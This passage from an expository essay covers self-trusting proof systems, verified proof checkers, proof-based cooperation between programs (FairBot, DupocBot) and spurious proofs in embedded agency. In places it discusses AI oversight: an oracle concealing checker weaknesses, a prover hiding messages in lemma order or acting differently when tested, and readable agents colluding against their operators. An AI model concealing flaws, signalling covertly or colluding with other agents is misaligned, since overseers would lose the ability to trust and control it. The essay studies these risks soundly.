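Fallenstein and Kumar get the extra strength by assuming that μ is as large as a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable size that can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining together fewer than μ smaller sets. A universe of that size satisfies the usual axioms about sets, so it can hold a model of HOL. The assumption is stronger than the proof needs, but set theorists have long studied it, which makes it easier to judge than a custom list of axioms.

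Only proofs in outer HOL may use the assumption, and φ may not mention μ, because μ cannot contain a copy of itself. The software therefore uses a stronger system to justify trusting a weaker one, as in the chain from T₃ down to T₀, but here people have written out the proofs and a computer has checked them.

### Replacing the part that approves replacements

*Model polymorphism* is a way to use such a reflection principle repeatedly. Fallenstein and Kumar illustrate it with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. One use of reflection is enough if every update must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, but if updates may change it, each version must be able to justify the next.

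Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and whatever versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Let LCA(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The argument for the initial version, v₀, then runs:

1. People prove Safe(0, v₀), which covers everything except replacement.
2. The program v₀ installs a version v only on receiving an inner proof of "for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v)".
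3. The extended reflection principle turns that proof into an outer fact: for every t, LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The outer statement needs one more cardinal than the inner one.
4. Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds if every v that v₀ installs satisfies Safe(t, v). So LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀).
5. Steps 1 and 4 give: for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₀).

The conclusion has the form that v₀ requires of its successors, so v₀ would pass its own test, and a successor that keeps the test can pass it too. A guarantee that covers three updates of v₀ uses LCA(3). The proof for its successor has only two updates left to cover, so it uses LCA(2). Each reflection uses one extra cardinal, but this is offset by having one fewer update to cover, just as the unknown κ in the dam example fell by one day with each handover. All the versions use the same logic.

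Someone still has to accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that all of these assumptions hold in a model built from a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much larger infinity that set theorists also use.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the work was done in software because Fallenstein thought that studying only the theory might leave researchers with a poor sense of where the engineering would be difficult. The worst difficulty was indeed one that the theory had not made obvious. Definitions in HOL can be polymorphic, so that "list" covers lists of numbers, lists of lists and other types of list, and the software has to build a matching piece of the model for every instance that a sentence uses. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script. It proves the reflection principle for any suitable predicate Safe, but the paper contains no operating system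 or agent. Toy agents were to be the next project.

### Checkers with proofs about them

Soundness of a logic does not guarantee that a program implements it correctly. Other projects have proved theorems about the program as well.

Jared Davis built the theorem prover Milawa starting from a short proof checker, A. According to the project's page at Kookamara, A checks a proof that a more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A could also prove. B then does the same for C, and so on. The last checker in the series is a full theorem prover that searches for proofs, and Davis used it to find the soundness proofs for the others. These proofs came to 13,000 theorems and 8 gigabytes, according to slides from Kookamara (2011).

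This self-verification avoids the Löbian obstacle because it shows only that if B accepts φ, then A proves φ, not that φ is true. The result concerns only the two programs and needs no large cardinal. However, B can prove only what A already can, though with less effort. Fallenstein and Kumar suggested an extensible version of HOL that would instead accept any new checker that comes with a proof that its theorems are true, so that later versions could prove more.

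Milawa's series of checkers depends on trusting the first one. In his dissertation, Davis "simply assumed" that it was correct, as ACL2's *MILAWA* puts it. Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, later used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 2,000-line Lisp kernel is faithful to that logic. They combined this with an earlier proof about the machine code of the Lisp system that runs the kernel. People who rely on the result must trust HOL4 and the mathematical description of the processor instead of the first checker.

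*Candle* (2025) applies the same standard within the HOL family. Candle is a clone of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Its main theorem is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers the kernel, the compiler and the interactive loop in which people type commands. Trusting Candle still requires believing that higher-order logic is consistent.

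Lean is a harder case because its logic is richer and its kernel has more features. Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean, and Carneiro has proved parts of it correct against a formal definition of Lean's typing rules. The work has uncovered one soundness bug in the kernel. Two gaps remained in the 2026 version of his paper.

One gap is unique typing, which the proof of the checker's correctness needs in some form. This property means that if an expression has two types, Lean's rules make those types equal. Carneiro had published a pen-and-paper proof of it, but he found an error in a technical lemma and now lists the property as a conjecture. The other gap, the largest on the theoretical side, concerns inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their elements. For example, the natural numbers are built from zero and successor.

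Even a finished proof would not show that the checker always halts, because Lean's rules allow computations that never end. Carneiro's program therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls. Lean also cannot prove its own soundness without extra assumptions. Carneiro's argument on paper for Lean's consistency assumes ZFC plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. As of January 2026, nobody had formalised the soundness proof, according to the abstract of the POPL talk *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

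In July, Lean's developers fixed the bug that worked even against comparator. Ramana Kumar, presumably the co-author of the 2015 paper, had found a missing check in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. The link blog skybrian-links, citing an account of the incident, reports that Lean4Lean had the bug too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's. Carneiro follows the C++ code closely so that a proof about his version will be strong evidence about the original, but this also makes Lean4Lean less useful as a second opinion than a checker written from scratch. The project's readme, Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean*, had already described it as not really an independent implementation.

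Progress since then has been quick. Two checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, con-leche and con-ron, come with soundness proofs relative to set theory. In Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test bench for some three dozen checkers, con-leche had accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs as of 28 November, though it declined nine of the tests. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes, against 34 for the official kernel. Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs but also seven of the 150 valid ones, which is a safer mistake than accepting an invalid proof. One of the valid test files is a 669-megabyte library named con-leche, apparently the checker's own code and proofs, and con-leche accepts it. On its own, this is weak evidence that con-leche is correct, because a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. The official kernel and most of the other checkers also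 accept the file, which is stronger evidence.

A soundness proof for the kernel also leaves out the software around it. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 displayed as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) attributes the error to a low-level function for cutting up strings, not to the kernel's logic. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. A theorem with Candle's scope, which extends down to the machine code, would have to account for such a function.

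Verifying a proof checker takes much the same work as attacking it. A prover that tries to prove a faulty kernel sound will get stuck at the fault, which is a good clue to how to make the kernel accept a false statement. A mathematical oracle asked to verify the kernel that checks its answers should therefore either produce a proof or learn something about where the kernel is weak. An honest oracle would report the weakness, but one that returns only a verdict could conceal it.

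### The network that writes the proofs

The theorems about checkers have roughly this form:

for every p and φ, if the checker accepts p as a proof of φ, then φ is true.

A neural prover can affect only p, and the theorem covers every p, whatever produced it. Proving the theorem therefore gives a network information about a few thousand lines of fixed code but none about its own weights, the billions of numbers set in training. The theorem belongs at level 3 of the four-level scale.

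Milawa comes closer to including the prover. Its final program searches for proofs and helped find theorems about itself. But its search consists of rules that a person wrote for a purpose, such as replacing an expression with an equal one, and people can prove that each rule is legitimate. Milawa needed no self-model to help prove theorems about itself, because it processed its own definition as it would any other program's.

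Suppose somebody tried to do the same for a neural network N that reads a sentence and answers "provable" or "not sure". The corresponding claim would be:

for every φ, if N with weights W answers "provable" to φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem does not block this claim, for the same reason it did not block Milawa's. But the claim is almost certainly false of any current network, since they all make mistakes, and a proof of even a weaker claim would have to deal with W. At two bytes per weight, 8 billion weights fill 16 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the Mathlib file in the Kernel Arena. Nobody chose the individual weights for a purpose, so the network has no separate rules that a proof could justify one at a time. Trying every input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-word inputs.

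Engineers can prove modest facts about small networks, such as that a classifier's answer stays the same when its input changes by less than some amount. To scale this up to a prover, they would need to understand the network's internal structure well enough to use it in a proof, which is the aim of several of Levine's problems.

Nobody needs such a result to trust theorems that the kernel has checked, but theorems about W would be useful for questions that the kernel cannot settle. One is whether N returns a proof whenever it has found one. Proving that it does would remove the doubt about a 0 from Alice's box. Others are whether N uses the order of its lemmas to carry a message, and whether it behaves differently when it can tell that people are testing it. Researchers would first have to define terms like "has found a proof" and "can tell" using the numbers in W.

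If N itself proved a theorem about W, it would still need self-location to apply the theorem to itself, and it could easily be mistaken about whether W describes it. The operators might be running a version with weights rounded to save memory, for which the theorem could fail. If they rewarded N for the proof by training it further, its weights would change, and the theorem would describe the earlier version.

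## Programs that cooperate by proving theorems about each other

Proving theorems about a short program is much easier than proving them about a neural network. Some short programs search for proofs about other programs, and two such programs can cooperate in a game where each would gain by cheating the other. Bob probably had these programs in mind when he told Alice that an AI could coordinate with future AIs and that there was proof of this.

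### The Prisoner's Dilemma with readable players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
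| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now suppose that each person submits a program to play for them, and that the programs read each other's source code before they move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a pair of programs such that neither person would do better by submitting a different one. In the ordinary game only mutual defection is stable in this way, but mutual cooperation can also be stable between programs that read each other.

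The simplest program that achieves this cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. It obtains its own code by the same trick that lets Gödel's sentence A(*a*) refer to itself. Two CliqueBots earn 2 each. Anyone who replaces one of them with a different program faces defection from the other and earns at most 1.

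However, if somebody adds a comment to one CliqueBot's code, the two no longer match and both defect. The programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would then have to do all the reasoning in advance.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so, as Levine explains, designers give each program a small probability of acting without simulating. Suppose each program cooperates outright 5 per cent of the time and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. The simulations are then nested 20 runs deep on average. The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. The drawback is that such a program also cooperates with a defector 5 per cent of the time.

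### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot. It cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects.

No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA proves only true sentences about what programs do. If the opponent defects, there is no such proof, so FairBot defects too.

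When FairBot plays itself, each copy seems to be waiting for the other to commit, which suggests that both will defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none of them got it right at first. The two copies cooperate. To see why, call them F₁ and F₂, let A be the sentence "F₁ cooperates with F₂", and let B be "F₂ cooperates with F₁". PA proves each of these lines:

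1. □B → A. F₁'s code makes it cooperate if PA proves B.
2. □A → B. The same holds for F₂.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines the first three lines.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Vladimir Slepnev found this result first, in an unpublished draft. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for the agent at the dam, but it helps here. PA proves line 4 from the programs' code, because a proof that they cooperate would cause them to cooperate.

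The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The same five lines prove this, with defection in place of cooperation.

FairBots do not need to share a programming language, or even a proof system. Barasz and colleagues showed that it is enough for both systems to contain a common system that can itself verify this and in which Löb's argument works. A FairBot that searches for Lean proofs should therefore cooperate with one that searches for HOL proofs. Even a FairBot whose axioms include the false claim that PA is inconsistent cooperates with one whose axioms include the claim that PA is consistent. (Other programs can exploit the one with the false axiom. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves that one equals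 zero will defect, but this FairBot has a proof that it cooperates.)

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a real fault. They give the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus is in effect a CooperateBot, because it could have mutated into something worse and did not, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

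PrudentBot fixes the fault. It cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, PA+1, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

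### Settling a match on a chain of worlds

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are *modal agents*. The move of a modal agent depends only on which sentences are provable about the opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. A formula can therefore describe the agent completely. For FairBot against an opponent X, it is:

FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot).

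*Provability logic* deals with formulas of this kind. Its rules for the box are D1 to D3 and Löb's theorem, and it leaves out the rest of arithmetic. To find out how two modal agents play, one evaluates their formulas on a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world is only a row in the calculation. The sentence □φ is true in a world if φ is true in every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed sentence is true there, including □(S0 = 0), the statement that PA is inconsistent.

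For FairBot against FairBot, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is.

- World 0: there are no lower worlds, so □A and □B are true. Both programs cooperate.
- World 1: A and B are both true in world 0, so □A and □B are true. Both programs cooperate.
- Every later world repeats this, because A and B have been true in all the worlds below it.

Against DefectBot, B is the sentence "DefectBot cooperates with FairBot", which is false in every world.

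- World 0: □B is true, because there is no lower world in which B could fail. FairBot cooperates.
- World 1: B is false in world 0, so □B is false. FairBot defects.
- Every later world also has world 0 below it, so FairBot defects there too.

The real outcome of a match is the one the chain settles on, so FairBot cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot. The chain also shows which proof system can prove each outcome. PA proves the sentences that hold in every world, PA+1 proves those that hold from world 1 upwards, and PA+2 (which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent) proves those that hold from world 2 upwards.

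| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's move against FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| FairBot's move against DefectBot | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| PrudentBot's move against PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect |

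The last row settles later because PrudentBot's formula nests one box inside another. PrudentBot searches for a proof of "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". This sentence is true in world 0, where PA is inconsistent, and false from world 1 on. With a box in front, it is true in worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on.

A few lines of Python are enough for the FairBot matches:

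```python
def play(rule_x, rule_y, worlds=10):
    x, y = [], []
    for _ in range(worlds):
        a, b = rule_x(y), rule_y(x)
        x.append(a)
        y.append(b)
    return x[-1], y[-1]

fairbot = lambda opponent: all(opponent)
defectbot = lambda opponent: False
```

Each rule receives the opponent's moves in the lower worlds, with True for cooperation. Python's `all` returns True for an empty list, as the rule for world 0 requires. The call `play(fairbot, fairbot)` returns True for both players, and `play(fairbot, defectbot)` returns False for both. Two members of Barasz's group wrote a fuller program that checked their results. Programs like these determine who cooperates with whom without training data, information about what an opponent or a game is, or a learned model of anything, including themselves.

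The number of worlds needed depends on the agents. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot, each of which defects in every world up to some number K. FairBot finds that a WaitFairBot defects in world 0, so it defects from world 1 on, and the two never cooperate. Every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some member of this family. This is one reason nobody has found a useful sense in which one modal agent is best.

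The method covers only modal agents. CliqueBot is not one, because it can treat two programs differently when their code differs, even if they always make the same moves. An agent that no modal agent can exploit may still be exploitable by other programs. For example, JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. It makes the same moves as FairBot against every modal agent, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that recognises FairBot's exact code, cooperates with it and defects against everything else will exploit JustBot every time.

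The method also describes programs that nobody can run. If there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, FairBot searches forever instead of defecting.

### Searches that have to end

A usable FairBot has to limit its search for proofs. Critch's FairBot_k checks every proof of up to k characters and defects if none of them shows that the opponent cooperates. Later work calls this program DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses it alongside other programs that cooperate with their own kind. One of them, CIMCIC, has a weaker condition for cooperating than DupocBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

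With a limit on length, the proof of Löb's theorem no longer goes through as it stands, because each use of D1, D2 or D3 now produces a longer proof, and the result might not fit. Critch proved a version that keeps track of the lengths. Write □_k φ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. Suppose the proof system S proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

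where the limit f(k) grows fast enough. Then there is a threshold beyond which S proves p(k) for every k.

For two copies of DupocBot(k), let p(k) be "both copies cooperate" and let f(k) be k. The condition holds because of how the programs work, so they cooperate once k is large enough. They can find the proof within their limit because a single general proof covers every k above the threshold. If that proof has N characters, Critch estimates that applying it to a particular k takes about 2N characters, plus a constant, plus the number of binary digits in k. If N is a million and k is 10,000,000, which has 24 binary digits, the programs need a proof of slightly more than two million characters and can search up to ten million.

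Critch also showed that programs with different code and different search limits cooperate, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches longer against a longer opponent. If checking a proof inside S takes a number of characters proportional to the proof's length, which Critch thought realistic, then extending the search limit by a little over 6ℓ² characters is enough against an opponent of ℓ characters. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, the extension is about six million characters.

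Nobody has worked out the threshold for a specific proof system. In problem MAIS-01, Levine asks for it and tells solvers to "establish the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". Levine does not explain what needed repair, but it may be the gap that GPT-5.6 Sol found in Critch's proof.

The 2016 version has a gap that fits the phrase "internal domination". The theorem requires f to grow fast enough, but its proof uses this fact inside S, and S may be unable to prove it. Suppose f(k) is k, unless some number up to k codes an S-proof that one equals zero, in which case f(k) is 0. Let p(k) be "no number up to k codes such a proof". S can prove the theorem's other condition for every k, because either p(k) is true or f(k) is 0, and no proof has zero characters. If S is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough.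 The theorem as worded in 2016 would then imply that S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, and so proves its own consistency, which is impossible. The theorem therefore also has to assume that S can prove how fast f grows. DupocBot easily meets this requirement, since S can prove that k outgrows any multiple of its number of digits. S must also be able to bound how much longer its proofs become when it checks them, which had remained an assumption.

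### Who cooperates, checked in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of that assumption in November 2026. Earlier work on these games had used an unspecified proof system with certain convenient properties. Duclaux and colleagues instead used PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. They measured a proof's length in symbols.

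Their system treats the two moves symmetrically, and they used this symmetry to settle the match between DupocBot and CupodBot, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had listed as an open problem in 2022. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Both bots have the same limit k.

1. Exchange "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in a proof. The result is still a valid proof and has the same length.
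2. Exchange the two words in both programs. Every search succeeds or fails as it did before, so each program now makes the opposite move.
3. The exchange turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot, so this is the original match with the players in each other's seats. It follows that DupocBot and CupodBot make opposite moves.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

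This holds for every k, with no unknown threshold, but it relies on the symmetry that Duclaux and colleagues built into their system. They had to construct special names for programs because a program's code number stays the same when the two words are swapped. The theorem does not cover a system that fixes "cooperate" as 1 and "defect" as 0, because such a system lacks this exact symmetry.

They also found an error in the 2022 paper, in which Critch, Dennis and Russell claimed that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" follows trivially, because the "if" part is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, the bounded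 form of Löb's theorem implies that it defects against everyone once its limit on proof length is large enough.

All of this is written in Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems, and took about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove one fact, that the system can check its own proofs with work that grows no faster than the 16th power of their length. Critch, Dennis and Russell had assumed that the work is proportional to the length. The weaker bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs that are very short compared with k. But it gives a poor estimate of the threshold, because the 16th power of the number of binary digits in k is larger than k until k is about 3 × 10³². The theorem is therefore no evidence that two DupocBots would cooperate at any limit a computer could search up to, although the true threshold may be far lower.

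Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 matches among twelve programs. The other nine depend on how hard it is to prove that a search has failed. Suppose a program looks through all proofs of up to k symbols for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the proved sentence false, so the program finds none and defects. The sentence is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. This means the proof system cannot always show within k symbols that a k-symbol search fails, because it could then prove this sentence within k symbols too.

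In one of the nine open matches, DupocBot plays a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. That program looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, fails to find one, and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's k-symbol search fails. If it finds one, both programs cooperate. If not, DupocBot defects and earns 3. The Lean theorem covers both cases. Deciding between them would require determining whether the system can prove in about n symbols that no contradiction has a proof of n symbols or fewer, which is an open problem.

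PrudentBot has the same difficulty. The original version avoids it by using PA+1, but a program with a limit on proof length can only search for longer proofs. Barasz and colleagues proved that two of the original PrudentBots cooperate, but it is not known whether two PrudentBots with the same limit do.

Language models wrote most of the Lean code. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models filled in the proofs, using the kernel's feedback. Every match has a theorem in a fixed format, and the build checks that every pair of programs used in the experiments is included. A reader who trusts Lean and the underlying logic library only has to check ten definitions.

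The paper's statement on AI tools lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Duclaux and colleagues used them to check mathematical arguments, write code, give feedback on methods, survey the literature and help with the writing. They say they did not use the models to propose or refine hypotheses, interpret results or set the direction of the research. This is close to the division of labour Kosoy recommended.

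The paper also extends the theory to programs with partial information about their opponents. In its simulations, where cooperation represents collusion between AI agents, more information generally led to more cooperation.

### What a copy of a prover could do with the theorem

To prove that two FairBots cooperate, a prover needs a few facts about each program's code, the rules for the box, and Löb's theorem. It does not need to represent the players' preferences, because the payoffs don't appear in the programs. The short Python program needs even less to reach the same result. The prover can also work in a different proof system from the one the programs use. For example, the Claude agents worked in Lean on theorems about programs that search for proofs in a version of PA.

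Yet copies of a prover closely resemble the programs in these theorems. They search for proofs, have the same code, and could be given each other's code. Critch pointed out in 2016 that people could already give a theorem prover its own source code and ask it to prove things about that code. With a few extra lines, a traditional prover such as Milawa would be a FairBot.

The theorem does not apply to a neural prover merely because the prover recognises that it is playing a copy of itself. Line 1 of the FairBot proof relies on reading from a program's code that the program cooperates whenever a certain proof exists, and nobody can prove such a statement about billions of weights. Knowing that its opponent is a copy would give the prover evidence that the copy thinks in a similar way, but not a proof, and the copy might have a different prompt or make different random choices.

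The system could still use the theorem by writing a FairBot and letting that program decide for it. This works only if the other side can read the program that will actually run and that program controls the decision. Barasz and colleagues warn that their setting is artificial for such reasons, citing its perfectly reliable exchange of source code and very long computations. When they ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate, they answer "no, not yet". A proof about FairBot cannot establish that the program is readable and in control, because that depends on which code the operators let each system see and what they let it control.

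Bob was therefore right that a proof exists, but it covers less than he suggested. Critch's theorem does not require the two programs to communicate or to have the same author, so an oracle built today could in principle cooperate with a program written later. But both would have to act on proofs about each other, and the oracle would need the later program's code, or at least a proof of how it behaves. Alice's oracle has neither, and its only choice is whether to return a proof.

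Neural networks are hard to read, but the protection this gives may not last if mathematicians make them legible, as Levine hopes. Duclaux and colleagues expect that tools for studying a network's internal computation will also help other AI agents reason about its behaviour. If researchers could prove that a network acts in a certain way whenever a certain proof exists, another network with the same tools could prove it too. Levine warns that agents that can read each other may collude against the people they work for, in ways that people can neither match nor detect.

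## Agents that reason about their own choices and decision rules

FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent's move and does not compute what would happen if it moved differently. An agent designed to get the best outcome has to work out what would happen under each of its options. If it can also read its own code, it may be able to prove which option it will take while it is still comparing them.

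In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He affects the game only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is part of that world, and because she makes only one, it is unclear what it means to say that another would have been worse. The standard theories of rational choice describe Alexei. A prover that answers questions about somebody else's program is in his position, but a prover built into an agent is in Emmy's if its proofs determine what the agent does.

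### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with. The world is a short program that sets U equal to A. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent has the code of both programs and works roughly like this:

```python
def agent():
    for x, y in [(5, 0), (10, 0), (10, 5)]:
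        if provable(f"(A=5 -> U={x}) and (A=10 -> U={y})"):
            return 5
    return 10
```

Here `provable` searches for a proof in PA, as FairBot does. Each sentence that the agent tests has the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", with x larger than y. The agent takes the $5 bill if it proves such a sentence, and otherwise it takes the $10 bill. Since the $10 bill is worth more, one would expect the search to fail. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5 bill. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0:

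if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

1. Suppose that PA proves P. The search then finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5 bill. So A = 5.
2. The world program then sets U to 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A is 5, the condition "A = 10" is false. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself by reading the two programs, so it proves □P → P.
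5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5 bill.

P is true, but its second half is true only because the agent does not take the $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a *spurious proof*. The agent rejects the $10 bill because it has proved that taking it would bring nothing, and it could prove that only because it rejects the bill. Thinking longer does not help, because the agent has made no mistake to find.

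*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that "PA proves P" and "the agent finds a proof of P" are different claims, and that only what the agent finds affects its actions. Step 1 does need the search to find a proof if one exists. Some versions of the problem guarantee this by giving the agent an oracle that correctly answers every question about provability. If the search is limited, the argument needs the bounded form of Löb's theorem and a search limit above the theorem's threshold, as it did for DupocBot.

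How the agent searches for proofs also matters. Suppose it looks for any proof about what its actions yield, shortest proofs first, and then takes the better action. It will take the $10 bill, because it is easy to prove that taking each bill yields its face value. But replacing the world program with an equivalent one that is harder to analyse makes that proof longer, while the spurious proof stays about as short because it doesn't depend on the complicated part.

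Making the agent unsure of itself doesn't help much either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can still reason the same way about the case in which it does. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always turns left and knows that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be insane. If it always turns left for this reason, its choice reflects nothing it has learned about the road on the right.

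### Refusing to know your own choice

The standard repair comes from Vladimir Nesov. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, showed why it works for an agent with a provability oracle. In the case of the two bills, the argument goes:

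1. Suppose PA proves "A is not 10". The agent then takes the $10 bill, so PA has proved something false. PA proves only true sentences, so there is no such proof.
2. Suppose PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 0". It also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the world program. U cannot be both, so PA proves "A is not 10", which step 1 rules out.
3. The same holds for the $5 bill. The only values the agent can prove are therefore 5 and 10, and it takes the $10 bill.

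The chain of worlds from the previous section gives the same answer, with both agents using an oracle and the repaired one testing the $5 bill first:

| Agent's choice | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the chicken rule | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| With the chicken rule | $5 | $10 | $10 |

In world 0 every boxed sentence is true, so the repaired agent "proves" that it won't take the $5 bill, and its rule then makes it take that bill. In world 1 it can prove that it won't take the $10 bill, because it didn't in world 0, so it takes the $10 bill. From world 2 on it can prove neither, so it compares the two amounts and takes the $10 bill. Because the agent takes the $5 bill in world 0, PA, the system it reasons in, cannot prove that it takes the $10 bill, although PA+1 can.

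An ideally rational agent that blocks its own self-knowledge seems odd. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) asked whether a simple agent could do without the chicken rule. He studied agents that test the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. An agent that first tests whether the $10 bill brings 0 and whether the $5 bill brings 5 ends up with $5, while one that first tests whether the $10 bill brings 10 ends up with $10. He proved that if a designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only order sure to lead to the best action begins by testing every action for a payoff at least as high as any possible one. This amounts to the chicken rule, because an action that the agent could prove it won't take would get the highest score.

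Benson-Tilsen was not happy with the result. He noted that nobody had shown that an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule, and that the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that the repaired agent can fall for another Löbian argument. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying behind. If it crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10 instead.

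1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is worth something better. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that the agent does not cross. But it does cross, and PA can confirm that too, so PA is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", this sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

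The agent does not cross. This might be excusable in an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can never prove that PA is consistent. But the post also gives a version for agents that weigh probabilities, in which the troll punishes an agent that crosses only because it gave crossing a probability of zero. That agent also refuses to cross, even if the explosion would lose it only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing would gain it 10, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

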